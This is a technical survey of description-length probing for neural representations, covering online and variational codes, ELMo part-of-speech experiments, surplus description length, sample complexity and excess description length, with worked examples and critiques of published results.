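The KL divergence is the code length of the weights, and the expectation is the code length of the labels given those weights. Training minimises the sum, so making a weight more precise is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many bits on the labels as it adds to the weights.

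Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits to the description length. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 6.6 bits. An unnecessary weight can keep the prior as its distribution, and then it adds no bits.

The code length for the weights is a KL divergence, even though Alice has to send actual numbers, because she can use bits-back coding. She draws the weights at random from $\beta$, taking the random choices from another message that she also wants to send. Sending the drawn weights takes $-\log_2 \alpha(\theta)$ bits plus a constant for rounding. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, reconstruct $\beta$ and read the other message off her choices. This recovers $-\log_2 \beta(\theta)$ bits plus the same constant, so the average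 net code length is the KL divergence.

For a given prior, the code is shortest when $\beta$ is the exact Bayesian posterior, and its length then equals the negative logarithm of the model evidence. Any other $\beta$ lengthens the code by its KL divergence from the posterior. Voita and Titov use a 2017 network compression method by Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, with a prior that favours weights at zero. The method removes whole unnecessary units from the probe, so the size of each trained probe can also be measured.

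### The online code

The online code avoids sending weights altogether:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure, a random seed and the block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = N$.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They end up with identical weights, because they started from the same seed.
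4. Alice codes the next block with this probe, and they go back to step 3 until Bob has all the labels.

If $\hat p_{t}$ is the probe trained on the first $t$ labels, the codelength is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 \hat p_{t_s}(y_i \mid r_i).$$

Voita and Titov trace this kind of coding, also called prequential coding, to a 1984 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Their first block contains 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks is about as large as all the earlier blocks combined, so the last one contains the second half of the data.

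A small example has 800 labels, with two equally common values, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. It compares two representations, one from which the label is easy to learn and one from which it is hard. Losses are in bits per label, and code lengths are in bits.

| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Loss, easy | Cost, easy | Loss, hard | Cost, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
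| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.11 | 44 | 0.40 | 160 |
| Total | | | 204 | | 515 |

Suppose that a final probe, trained on all 800 labels, has a loss of 0.10 bits per label on them with either representation. If Bob had that probe from the start, sending him the labels would take 80 bits, which is the data part of the code. The remaining bits, 124 for the easy representation and 435 for the hard one, are needed because Bob has to learn the probe along the way. Voita and Titov interpret them as the model part of the code. Because the data part is calculated from the training loss, nearly the whole codelength counts as the model part if a probe memorises its labels.

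The online codelength is also an area under the learning curve. If every block contained a single label, the average codelength over random orders would be $L(0) + L(1) + \dots + L(N-1)$, where $L(n)$ is the height of the curve after $n$ labels and $L(0)$ is $\log_2 K$. With larger blocks, the sum uses the height at the start of each block for every label in that block. Since the loss usually falls as the probe gets more labels, this usually makes the codelength slightly longer than it would be with single-label blocks.

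The earlier formula for the excess loss of logistic regression shows how large the model part should be in a well-behaved case. If a probe with $d$ weights is $d/(2n)$ nats above its best loss after $n$ labels, the total excess over a dataset of $N$ labels is about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln N$ nats, or $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 N$ bits. Each doubling of the dataset adds $d/2$ bits to the model part, which is 5 bits and 500 bits for the two representations that V-information could not distinguish, with 10 and 1,000 coordinates. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, quote the same term for the Bayesian code and for codes that send the weights directly, but only under strong assumptions that deep networks usually violate.

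### Codelengths for ELMo

In their main experiment, Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, in which each word is randomly assigned a tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, a setting known to have low selectivity. Layer 0 of ELMo is its embedding layer, which does not use context. Each cell gives the result for the real task and then the control task, with accuracies in percent and codelengths in kbits.

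| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 302 kbits to send and the real ones take 173. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

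Accuracy and description length measure different things, so Voita and Titov go too far in concluding that at layer 0 description length is correct and accuracy is not. Layer 0 identifies the word, which is enough to determine its random control tag but not the real tag of an ambiguous word. After training, the control tags are therefore more predictable from layer 0 than the real ones. They take more bits in total because the probe has to learn them word by word, but with enough text over a fixed vocabulary they would take fewer.

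The variational code shows where the extra bits go. The weights cost several times more for control tags than for real ones, and the pruned probes differ in size too. Every probe started with 1,024 inputs and 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and these are the numbers that remained:

| Layer | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
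| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

At layer 1, this leaves about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang set probe sizes by hand and found that smaller probes are more selective, whereas here training determines the size.

### How stable the scores are

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code. They take this as evidence that description length removes the need to search for a good probe setting.

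On the real task, online codelength was stable across the ten probe settings, varying only from 87 to 96 kbits at layer 1, and it was always at least 19 kbits longer at layer 2. On the control task, it varied from 477 to 790 kbits at layer 1, with the smallest probes needing the most bits. The real task therefore always had the shorter codelength, but the size of the gap depended on the probe. Accuracy on the real task was just as steady across these settings (97.5 to 97.8% at layer 1) and was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 in all ten. However, changing the random seed could reverse the two layers' accuracies, while their codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

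All ten settings are MLPs, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether a linear probe would give the same ranking.

### An untrained network on seven tasks

The other comparison is between ELMo and a copy in which random orthonormal matrices replace all weights above layer 0. The copy keeps the trained embeddings, so it is less random than Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. In each of the seven tasks, the probe labels a word, a phrase, or a pair of words or phrases, and receives only the vectors of the words involved. The labels cover parts of speech, dependencies, types of phrase (constituents), named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and relations between two nouns, such as instrument and user.

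The codelengths below are for the online code, in kbits. The last column, calculated from them, shows the bits that the untrained layer 1 saves compared with layer 0, as a share of what the trained layer 1 saves.

| Task | Training labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1, untrained | Layer 1, trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2,070,382 | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Constituents | 1,851,590 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
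| Dependencies | 203,919 | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Entities | 128,738 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 38% |
| Semantic roles | 598,983 | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |
| Coreference | 207,830 | 60 | 65 | 51 | below 0 |
| Relations | 6,851 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 58% |

The trained layer has the shorter code on every task, by 14 kbits out of 65 for coreference and by nearly half for constituents. Random mixing of neighbouring words already helps a lot with parts of speech and dependencies, but hardly at all with constituents and semantic roles.

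Voita and Titov say that the gain from context is at least twice as large for the trained network as for the untrained one on all tasks. They measure this gain by compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one, which exaggerates differences between short codes because it divides by a small number. On parts of speech, compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 for the untrained layer and 58.8 for the trained one, so the trained gain is more than twice as large. In bits, however, the trained layer saves only 1.6 times as much as the untrained one. With the variational code, the trained network's gain is less than twice as large for parts of speech and dependencies, even when measured by compression.

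The two codes also sometimes order the layers differently. For entities and relations, the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 than at layer 1, while the variational code is longer. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter than the online code for the untrained network (54.3 kbits against 56.8) but longer for the trained one (65 against 55). These differences are small except for the last, but they mean that the choice of code can change the result of a close comparison.

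The size of the pruned probe clearly separated real tags from control tags, but it is a poor indicator of whether the network was trained. For parts of speech at layer 1, pruning left 878 inputs and hidden layers of 42 and 172 units with the trained network, and 876 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 228 units with the untrained one.

Codelength also looks more sensitive than accuracy partly because of its scale. When the untrained layer replaces the trained one, the probe's codelength for parts of speech grows by about half, from 192 to 294 kbits, while its error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The same change seems small when reported as a drop in accuracy from 97.8% to 95.7%. Description length is most useful where its ranking differs from that of accuracy, as it does for the control tags at layer 0.

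### Earlier codes for whole networks

Blier and Ollivier asked whether deep networks compress their training labels at all, given how many weights they have. They used two standard sets of small images, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). A uniform code takes 199 kbits for the MNIST labels and 166 kbits for the CIFAR-10 labels. The variational code took either 22.2 or 24.1 kbits on MNIST (the paper gives both figures) and 89.0 kbits on CIFAR-10. The online code took 4.1 kbits on MNIST and 45.3 kbits on CIFAR-10. The networks with the best online codes were also more accurate on CIFAR-10, at about 93% against less than 67% for the variational code.

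This result is strange because variational training minimises its own codelength directly, yet that codelength is still two to six times the online one. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect, that the distributions they allow for $\beta$ may be too simple, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the online one. In the part-of-speech experiment, by contrast, the variational code was slightly shorter than the online code. Voita and Titov speculate that their variational method is better. Probes are also much smaller than image networks and start from vectors that already separate many of the labels, which may make the posterior easier to approximate.

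The same paper proves that no method can reliably compress labels drawn uniformly at random. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so most of the $K^N$ possible label sequences have no short program. The chance of saving more than about $\delta$ bits over the uniform code is at most $2^{-\delta}$. Hewitt and Liang's control tags are also random, but every occurrence of a word has the same tag, so they compress from about 5,200 kbits to 302 kbits at layer 0.

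In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama et al. (2019) applied the online code to language models to measure how quickly they learn a new task. They fine-tuned BERT and an ELMo-based model in full, so the codelengths describe whole models rather than frozen representations. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the codelength was 102.4 kbits for BERT and 113.0 kbits for the ELMo-based model. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the codelengths were 89.3 and 132.2 kbits. BERT was also the more accurate model on both datasets.

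Codelength improved much more than the final score when Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT on other labelled tasks, including other question-answering datasets, before training it on SQuAD. Its codelength fell from 102.4 to 31.7 kbits, while its final F1 score, which measures how well the predicted answers overlap the true ones, rose only from 86.5 to 87.1. The additional training had taught the model what a question-answering task is, and it reached an F1 score of 62.9 before training on any SQuAD examples.

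Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) summarised learning curves more simply in *oLMpics*. They kept the vectors frozen, trained the small network that turns a vector into a word prediction, and measured accuracy after 62 to 4,000 examples. They used two scores: MAX, the best accuracy on the curve, and WS, an average that gives more weight to small training sets. When choosing the older of two people, RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT-large both had a MAX of 100%, but WS was 98% for RoBERTa and 82% for BERT. Without any training, RoBERTa had 98% accuracy and BERT had 70%.

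Talmor and colleagues describe WS as related to the online code. Both reward fast learning, but WS gives the most weight to the start of the learning curve, while the online code gives the most weight to the end. With doubling blocks, the last probe in the online code trains on half of the labels and encodes the other half, so a well-trained probe encodes half of the data. Early losses matter only if they are much higher than later ones. WS is the better summary for someone who will only have a few hundred labels.

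### What the codelength depends on

A codelength is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description of the labels, and a better learner would lower it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) finds a conceptual gap between the codes that people use for neural networks and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The "minimum" in minimum description length is therefore the minimum for a particular set-up, and several parts of that set-up affect it.

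The codelength also depends on how the data is divided into blocks. If Alice and Bob in the small example train only once, after 100 labels, it rises from 204 to 310 bits for the easy representation and from 515 to 765 bits for the hard one, though neither representation has changed. The first block normally takes the same number of bits for every representation because it is sent with a uniform code. This hardly matters in the ELMo experiment, where the block is 950 words and takes 5.2 kbits. The block's size mattered a great deal for Yogatama and colleagues, whose first SQuAD block contained 10,000 examples, an eighth of the data. Their model with extra training could predict this block while the other had to use the uniform code, and they name this as a major reason for the drop to 31.7 kbits. A first block can also be too small to train on. For the relation task, 0.1% of the data is seven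 examples, fewer than the 19 possible labels.

A probe's total code length in prequential coding depends on which labels come first. If the dataset lists all nouns before the first verb, the first verbs will take very many bits to encode. An exact Bayesian learner would get the same total in any order, because its predictions multiply to the same joint probability, but a probe trained by gradient descent may not. Averaging over several random orders is a simple remedy. Alice and Bob can also shuffle the labels they already share as often as they like while training, so an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Blier and Ollivier's paper was mistaken in objecting that prequential coding cannot shuffle the data. The reviewer also objected that a network might overfit to rules based on the order.

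The variational code replaces these choices with the choice of a prior. Blier and Ollivier tried normal priors with various widths and got similar codelengths. But when He and Lin (2020) compressed images of digits with a generative network in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, their Bayesian code did well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1, and it did best when the bits for encoding the weights were left out. Their blocks were whole classes of digits, which is an unusually hard case, and the prior's contribution to the codelength matters less as the dataset grows. Still, a comparison of variational codelengths is more convincing if it holds for several priors, and Voita and Titov report only one kind.

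Large networks can overfit the first few labels so badly that they do worse than the uniform code. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, one CIFAR-10 network beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the bits it had lost earlier. Switching to the best available model for each block reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Keeping the same network and choosing only when to stop training it, from at most ten options, reduced the total to 34.9 kbits. Telling Bob which option Alice chose takes at most 3.3 bits per block.

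Early stopping can also use labels that the description length leaves out. Voita and Titov's standard probes stop training according to their loss on a development set of 40,117 words, and the online code uses the standard training procedure. If the code is taken literally, Bob must already have those labels. They outnumber the training labels of each of the first six probes, the largest of which trains on about 30,400 words. This probably affects all layers in much the same way, but it makes the early probes look better than probes that have only 950 labels in total. Yogatama and colleagues were stricter and chose the training settings for each block by how well they had worked on the previous block.

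Codelengths are comparable between representations when the dataset, blocks, order and learner are the same, but comparing them between papers is much riskier.

### Later uses of description length

*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online code to test whether models that inflect words encode phonological features, such as whether a sound is voiced. The paper divides the uniform codelength by the online one to compare languages with different numbers of sounds and examples. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) probes language models for gender and also reports "compression", but divides the online codelength by the uniform one. ELMo's first layer would score 53 on parts of speech by the first definition and 0.019 by the second, so a higher score means better compression only under the first.

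Either ratio can mislead when labels are unbalanced. If 90% of sounds lack a feature, the label entropy is 0.47 bits, and a code that ignores the representation compresses the labels by a factor of about 2.1 once it has learned the proportions. Dividing by the label entropy instead of $\log_2 K$ would correct for this.

The online code's main practical drawback is that it requires a new probe for every block. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, instead updates one probe continually and mixes older examples into each update. This is still a valid code because Bob can make the same updates, but it measures how well this particular learner predicts new labels as it updates, so the codelength won't match the one from full retraining. By the paper's standard, a selective probe should achieve no compression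 on its control task. The ELMo experiment could not have met this standard, because each word always gets the same control tag, which makes the tags compressible.

Researchers have also used description length for more than probing single properties. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), reprinted in Sun's (2026) thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses it to evaluate explanations that mark the parts of an input most important to a model's prediction.

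In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) aim for a long code. They train text classifiers so that the internal vectors no longer reveal attributes such as an author's gender or race, then measure how many bits an off-the-shelf MLP needs to transmit those attributes. This is a better check than accuracy alone, since a probe may reach the same accuracy after scrubbing but with much more effort. A codelength close to the uniform one still doesn't show that the attribute is gone, just as a V-information of zero doesn't. With codelength, even the same probe might recover the attribute if it had ten times the data.

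## The data needed to reach a chosen loss

Whitney and colleagues object that description length and validation loss both depend on the size of the dataset. Description length grows with every label, and validation loss is a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data after training on all the available labels. The size of a dataset often depends on how many labels somebody could afford, yet it can determine which of two representations scores better. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a loss instead and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it.

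### A noisy copy of the label against the raw bits

In one example, each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits. A secret string $s$ marks some of the positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the marked bits are 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and the other is the raw string $x$.

A probe on the noisy copy can output its input unchanged. This works from the start, but its accuracy never exceeds $1-\alpha$. A probe on the raw bits has to find $s$. Each labelled string gives it one linear equation (modulo 2) in the unknown bits of $s$, and $d$ independent equations determine $s$ exactly, after which every prediction is right. The chance that $N$ random strings do not contain $d$ independent ones falls exponentially as $N$ grows beyond $d$.

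Suppose $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The best probe on the noisy copy has a loss of 0.469 bits at every training size. On the raw bits, the label of a new string is certain if the string is a sum of earlier ones, and otherwise both labels are equally likely. The average loss therefore stays near 1 bit for more than 90 labels and then drops sharply, to 0.61 bits after 99 labels, 0.39 after 100 and 0.06 after 103.

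The description length with the raw bits never exceeds 100 bits, because only a string that is independent of the earlier ones adds a bit, and at most 100 strings can be. With the noisy copy, it grows by 0.469 bits per label without limit. Validation loss is therefore lower with the noisy copy up to 99 labels and with the raw bits from 100, but description length is not lower with the raw bits until 214 labels, so the two measures disagree at 150 labels.

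The number of labels that a representation requires always depends on the learner. The numbers above are for a probe that solves linear equations, which ordinary probes don't do. A linear logistic probe extracts nothing about the xor of two bits or the parity of a hundred. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner needs exponentially many random examples to learn parity if its memory grows more slowly than $d^2$. Solving the equations means storing up to $d$ strings of $d$ bits.

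### A slice and an area

Let $L(N)$ again be the height of the learning curve after $N$ labels. Whitney and colleagues define the ε sample complexity as the smallest number of labels at which the loss falls to a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$N_\varepsilon = \min\{N : L(N) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

On a plot of the learning curve, the amount of data needed to reach loss $\varepsilon$ is the dataset size at which the curve meets a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$. Validation loss is the curve's height at the size of the given dataset.

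Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \left[L(i) - \varepsilon\right]_+,$$

where $[c]_+$ is $c$ if $c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Unlike the online codelength, SDL leaves out the area below $\varepsilon$, so labels beyond the crossing add nothing to it. In the story of Alice and Bob, it is the number of extra bits or nats that Alice sends because Bob doesn't already own a predictor with loss $\varepsilon$.

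The small example with 800 labels shows how the two measures work. Its probes trained on 100, 200 and 400 labels, and Alice used each probe to code the next block. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the calculation is:

| Labels | Loss, easy | Surplus, easy (bits) | Loss, hard | Surplus, hard (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.95 | 75 |
| 201–400 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 | 120 |
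| 401–800 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Total | | 90 | | more than 355 |

The probe on the easy representation first gets below the tolerance after training on 200 labels, so its estimated sample complexity is 200. The probe on the hard representation still has a loss of 0.40 bits after 400 labels, so we can report only that its sample complexity is more than 400 labels and its surplus is more than 355 bits.

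### Estimation and its assumption

Whitney and colleagues train probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They average the losses over several random subsets and initialisations, and sum the surplus in blocks as in the table. To estimate sample complexity more precisely, they can also train probes at more sizes inside the interval where the loss first crosses $\varepsilon$.

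Both estimates assume that more data never raises the average loss. Without this assumption, we couldn't know that the infinitely many terms after the crossing are zero. Whitney and colleagues think that any reasonable learning algorithm satisfies it. This is mostly right, but some of Blier and Ollivier's image networks started out worse than the uniform code, so training on a few labels raised their loss before more labels lowered it. A rise before the crossing does little harm, because the sum includes it if the training sizes are close enough together, but the sum would miss a rise after the crossing.

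If the loss is still above $\varepsilon$ at the largest training size, the software returns a lower bound, as in the example. This is an advantage over validation loss and description length, which rank the representations even if no probe has learned anything useful yet. But we can't tell from a lower bound whether more labels would help or whether the probe can never reach $\varepsilon$.

The theory is stricter than the practice. Whitney and colleagues prove an error bound for a version that trains on $K$ independent datasets at every size up to $M$, with losses cut off so that they lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated SDL is within

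$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true value, provided that the true crossing comes before $M$. For $M = 1{,}000$, $K = 100$ and 95% confidence, that is 230, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1,000, and it takes about 100,000 labels. The experiments below used subsets of a single dataset, with eight or four repeats.

The version with the guarantee also requires a measured loss of at most $\varepsilon/2$ before an estimate counts as complete, which leaves room for sampling error. If the probe's best loss lies between $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon$, this requirement can never be met, even though both measures are finite. In the published tables, the crossing is the first measured loss below $\varepsilon$.

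### Three representations of handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST digits and MLP probes with two hidden layers of 512 units. It compared the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the eight-number code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reproduce the digits without their labels. The tolerance was 0.1 nats. Losses and lengths are in nats, and sample complexity is in labels.

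| Labels available | Measure | CIFAR network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Validation loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Description length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | SDL | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| 60 | Sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Validation loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Description length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
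| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the lowest validation loss and description length of the three representations. With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR network is clearly ahead and the autoencoder has the highest loss. A plausible reason is that the autoencoder's eight numbers are few enough to learn from quickly but lose some detail that distinguishes the digits. SDL and sample complexity do not identify a best representation at 60 labels, which is correct because the ranking changes with more data.

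At the larger size, the measures still rank the pixels and the autoencoder differently. Description length is slightly lower for the autoencoder because it does better with few labels, while validation loss and sample complexity are lower for the pixels. SDL doesn't yet give a ranking, since the autoencoder's lower bound of 1,705 nats is below the pixels' 1,837. If the autoencoder's loss stayed at 0.13, about 4,400 more labels would raise its bound above the pixels' value.

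The sample complexities are also less precise than they look, because successive training sizes differ by a factor of about 1.57. The probe on the CIFAR network reached the tolerance between about 2,170 and 3,395 labels, and the probe on the pixels between about 20,400 and 31,936.

### The layers of ELMo

The second experiment repeated the part-of-speech task on ELMo's three layers, with the two-hidden-layer probe and the code of Voita and Titov. The tolerance was again 0.1.

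| Labels available | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Validation loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | SDL | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 461 | Sample complexity | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | Validation loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | SDL | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
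| 474,838 | Sample complexity | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Whitney and colleagues define their measures in nats, but the losses and lengths in this table appear to be in bits. For layer 0, coding the other half of the dataset at 0.17 per label would bring the description length to about 173,000, which matches the 173 kbits that Voita and Titov reported for the whole dataset.

Layer 0 has the shortest description length at 461 labels, and layer 1 has the shortest at 474,838. Layer 1 has the lowest validation loss here at both sizes, though by only 0.01 at the smaller size, while the order of layers 0 and 2 reverses. This differs from Whitney and colleagues' statement that the representation with the lowest validation loss also changes between the two sizes.

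SDL separates layers 1 and 2 much more than description length does. Layer 2's description length is 24% longer than layer 1's, while its SDL is 2.6 times as large and its sample complexity about twice as large. Most of a long code consists of labels that a good probe encodes at close to its final loss, and SDL removes that part by subtracting $\varepsilon$.

The SDL values are uncertain. At 461 labels no layer has reached the tolerance, so SDL should be about 46 ($0.1 \times 461$) less than the description length. The actual differences range from 406 to 481. (On MNIST, the corresponding difference at 60 labels is exactly 6, as expected.) The SDL and description length rows therefore cannot come from the same calculation on the same curve, and it is safer to compare layers within a row than to rely on any single value.

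Layer 0 may never reach the tolerance, because it ignores context and can't determine the tags of ambiguous words. If its lowest possible loss is above 0.1, both of its lower bounds will keep rising as the amount of labeled data grows.

### Is surplus description length finite?

Whitney and colleagues first define SDL with $\varepsilon$ equal to the true conditional entropy, and say that it improves on description length because it is bounded. It is bounded in the parity example. The raw bits determine the label, so the conditional entropy is zero. The probe only has to identify one of $2^{100}$ possible secret strings, so the total surplus is at most 100 bits however many labels there are.

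The claim fails for most probes because their weights are continuous. For a logistic probe with $d$ weights, the excess loss after $i$ labels is about $d/(2i)$ nats. Over $N$ labels, this adds up to $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln N$ nats, the same as the model part of the online code, and the sum grows without limit as $N$ increases.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They treat SDL as the information a Bayesian agent gains about its weights from the data. As data accumulate, the agent's distribution over the weights narrows towards a single point, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. They consider this a drawback of SDL and prefer their own measure, Bayesian mutual information, which converges.

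Slower learning makes the sum grow faster. If the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the sum grows in proportion to $N^{1-\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.5$, a hundred times as many labels make the sum ten times as large. In physics work on prediction, *Predictability, complexity and learning* interprets the area under a suitably measured learning curve as the useful information accumulated. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* describes the same two kinds of growth for a related quantity. For models with a fixed number of parameters, it grows in proportion to that number times the logarithm of the amount of data. It can grow as a power of the amount of data when no finite set of parameters describes the distribution.

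The objection loses most of its force once $\varepsilon$ is above the loss that the probe converges to, as it has to be for any representation with a finite entry in the tables. Call the margin between them $\gamma$. The excess loss $d/(2i)$ falls below $\gamma$ at

$$N_\varepsilon \approx \frac{d}{2\gamma},$$

and the surplus is zero from there on, so the sum is finite. The 500 and 50,000 labels calculated earlier for probes on 10 and 1,000 coordinates are sample complexities with a margin of 0.01 nats.

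Tightening the tolerance so that $\gamma$ falls to a tenth of its value multiplies the sample complexity by ten but adds only about $\frac{d}{2}\ln 10$ nats to SDL, because each extra label adds very little surplus. Sample complexity is therefore much more sensitive than SDL to the exact choice of $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is close to the probe's best loss.

If $\varepsilon$ is below the loss that the probe converges to, every further label adds at least the difference to SDL, so SDL is infinite and no number of labels is enough to reach $\varepsilon$. Whitney and colleagues require $\varepsilon$ to be at least the conditional entropy given the original input, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the representation may have lost information that the input had, or the probe may be too weak to use what remains. In the parity example, that entropy is zero, so any positive $\varepsilon$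 is allowed, but no probe on the noisy copy gets below 0.469 bits.

### Who chooses the tolerance

For an application, Whitney and colleagues want the design of the system to determine $\varepsilon$. If a detector only needs to be right on 80% of video frames and labels are expensive, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. Sample complexity works with accuracy or any other score that improves with more data, whereas SDL needs log loss to be interpreted as a code length.

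For research, they recommend benchmarks that fix the task, the probe and the tolerance. They would set the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data, which at least shows that the loss is achievable. But that loss depends on how many labels the model had, and a better model would lower it. A small probe on a frozen representation may also be unable to reach it, however much data the probe is trained on.

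The ranking can change with $\varepsilon$ as well as with $N$. In the parity example, the noisy copy ranks first at a tolerance of 0.5 bits because it meets that tolerance at once, while the raw bits need 100 labels and have an SDL of about 49 bits. At 0.1 bits, the raw bits need 103 labels and have an SDL of about 89 bits, and the noisy copy never meets the tolerance. The MNIST result also depends on the tolerance. At 0.75 nats instead of 0.1, the autoencoder would have won because it would have needed at most 60 labels and the CIFAR network more than 60.

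Both reversals happen because the learning curves cross. If one curve is below the other at every training size, as in the earlier example of representations A and B, it has the smaller SDL and the smaller sample complexity at every tolerance where they are finite. The choice of $\varepsilon$ then affects only the size of the gap. If the curves cross, results at a single tolerance don't reveal the crossing, just as results at a single dataset size don't. Whitney and colleagues argue for $\varepsilon$ because it makes explicit what counts as solving the task. That argument is good when somebody needs a detector, but weaker when the question is whether a layer encodes parts of speech, since nothing about that question makes 0.1 a better tolerance than 0.3. Results for several tolerances would be more informative in that case.

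### Measuring from the final loss instead

One way to avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ is to subtract the loss the learner actually reached. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this for fine-tuning language models. Their excess description length (EDL) is the online codelength minus $N$ times the final model's test loss. They object that SDL requires unlimited data and knowledge of the best achievable loss. The second objection applies only when SDL is measured from that best loss, since choosing $\varepsilon$ doesn't require knowing it.

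Donoway and colleagues also state that EDL converges to SDL with unlimited data. This is true of the difference per label, which goes to zero, but not always of the total difference. If a probe's final loss exceeds the best loss by $d/(2N)$, EDL stays $N \times d/(2N) = d/2$ nats below SDL however large $N$ gets. If the excess shrinks as $N^{-\beta}$ instead, with $\beta$ below 1, EDL approaches $\beta$ times SDL, which is half of it for $\beta = 0.5$.

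EDL suits their purpose of measuring how much a model learned from its training data. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero, because nothing the model learns lowers its test loss. They hope to use EDL to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. They report that EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows in the first case, but initially rises in the second. EDL can be negative if training makes the model generalise worse, for instance when training continues long after overfitting begins.

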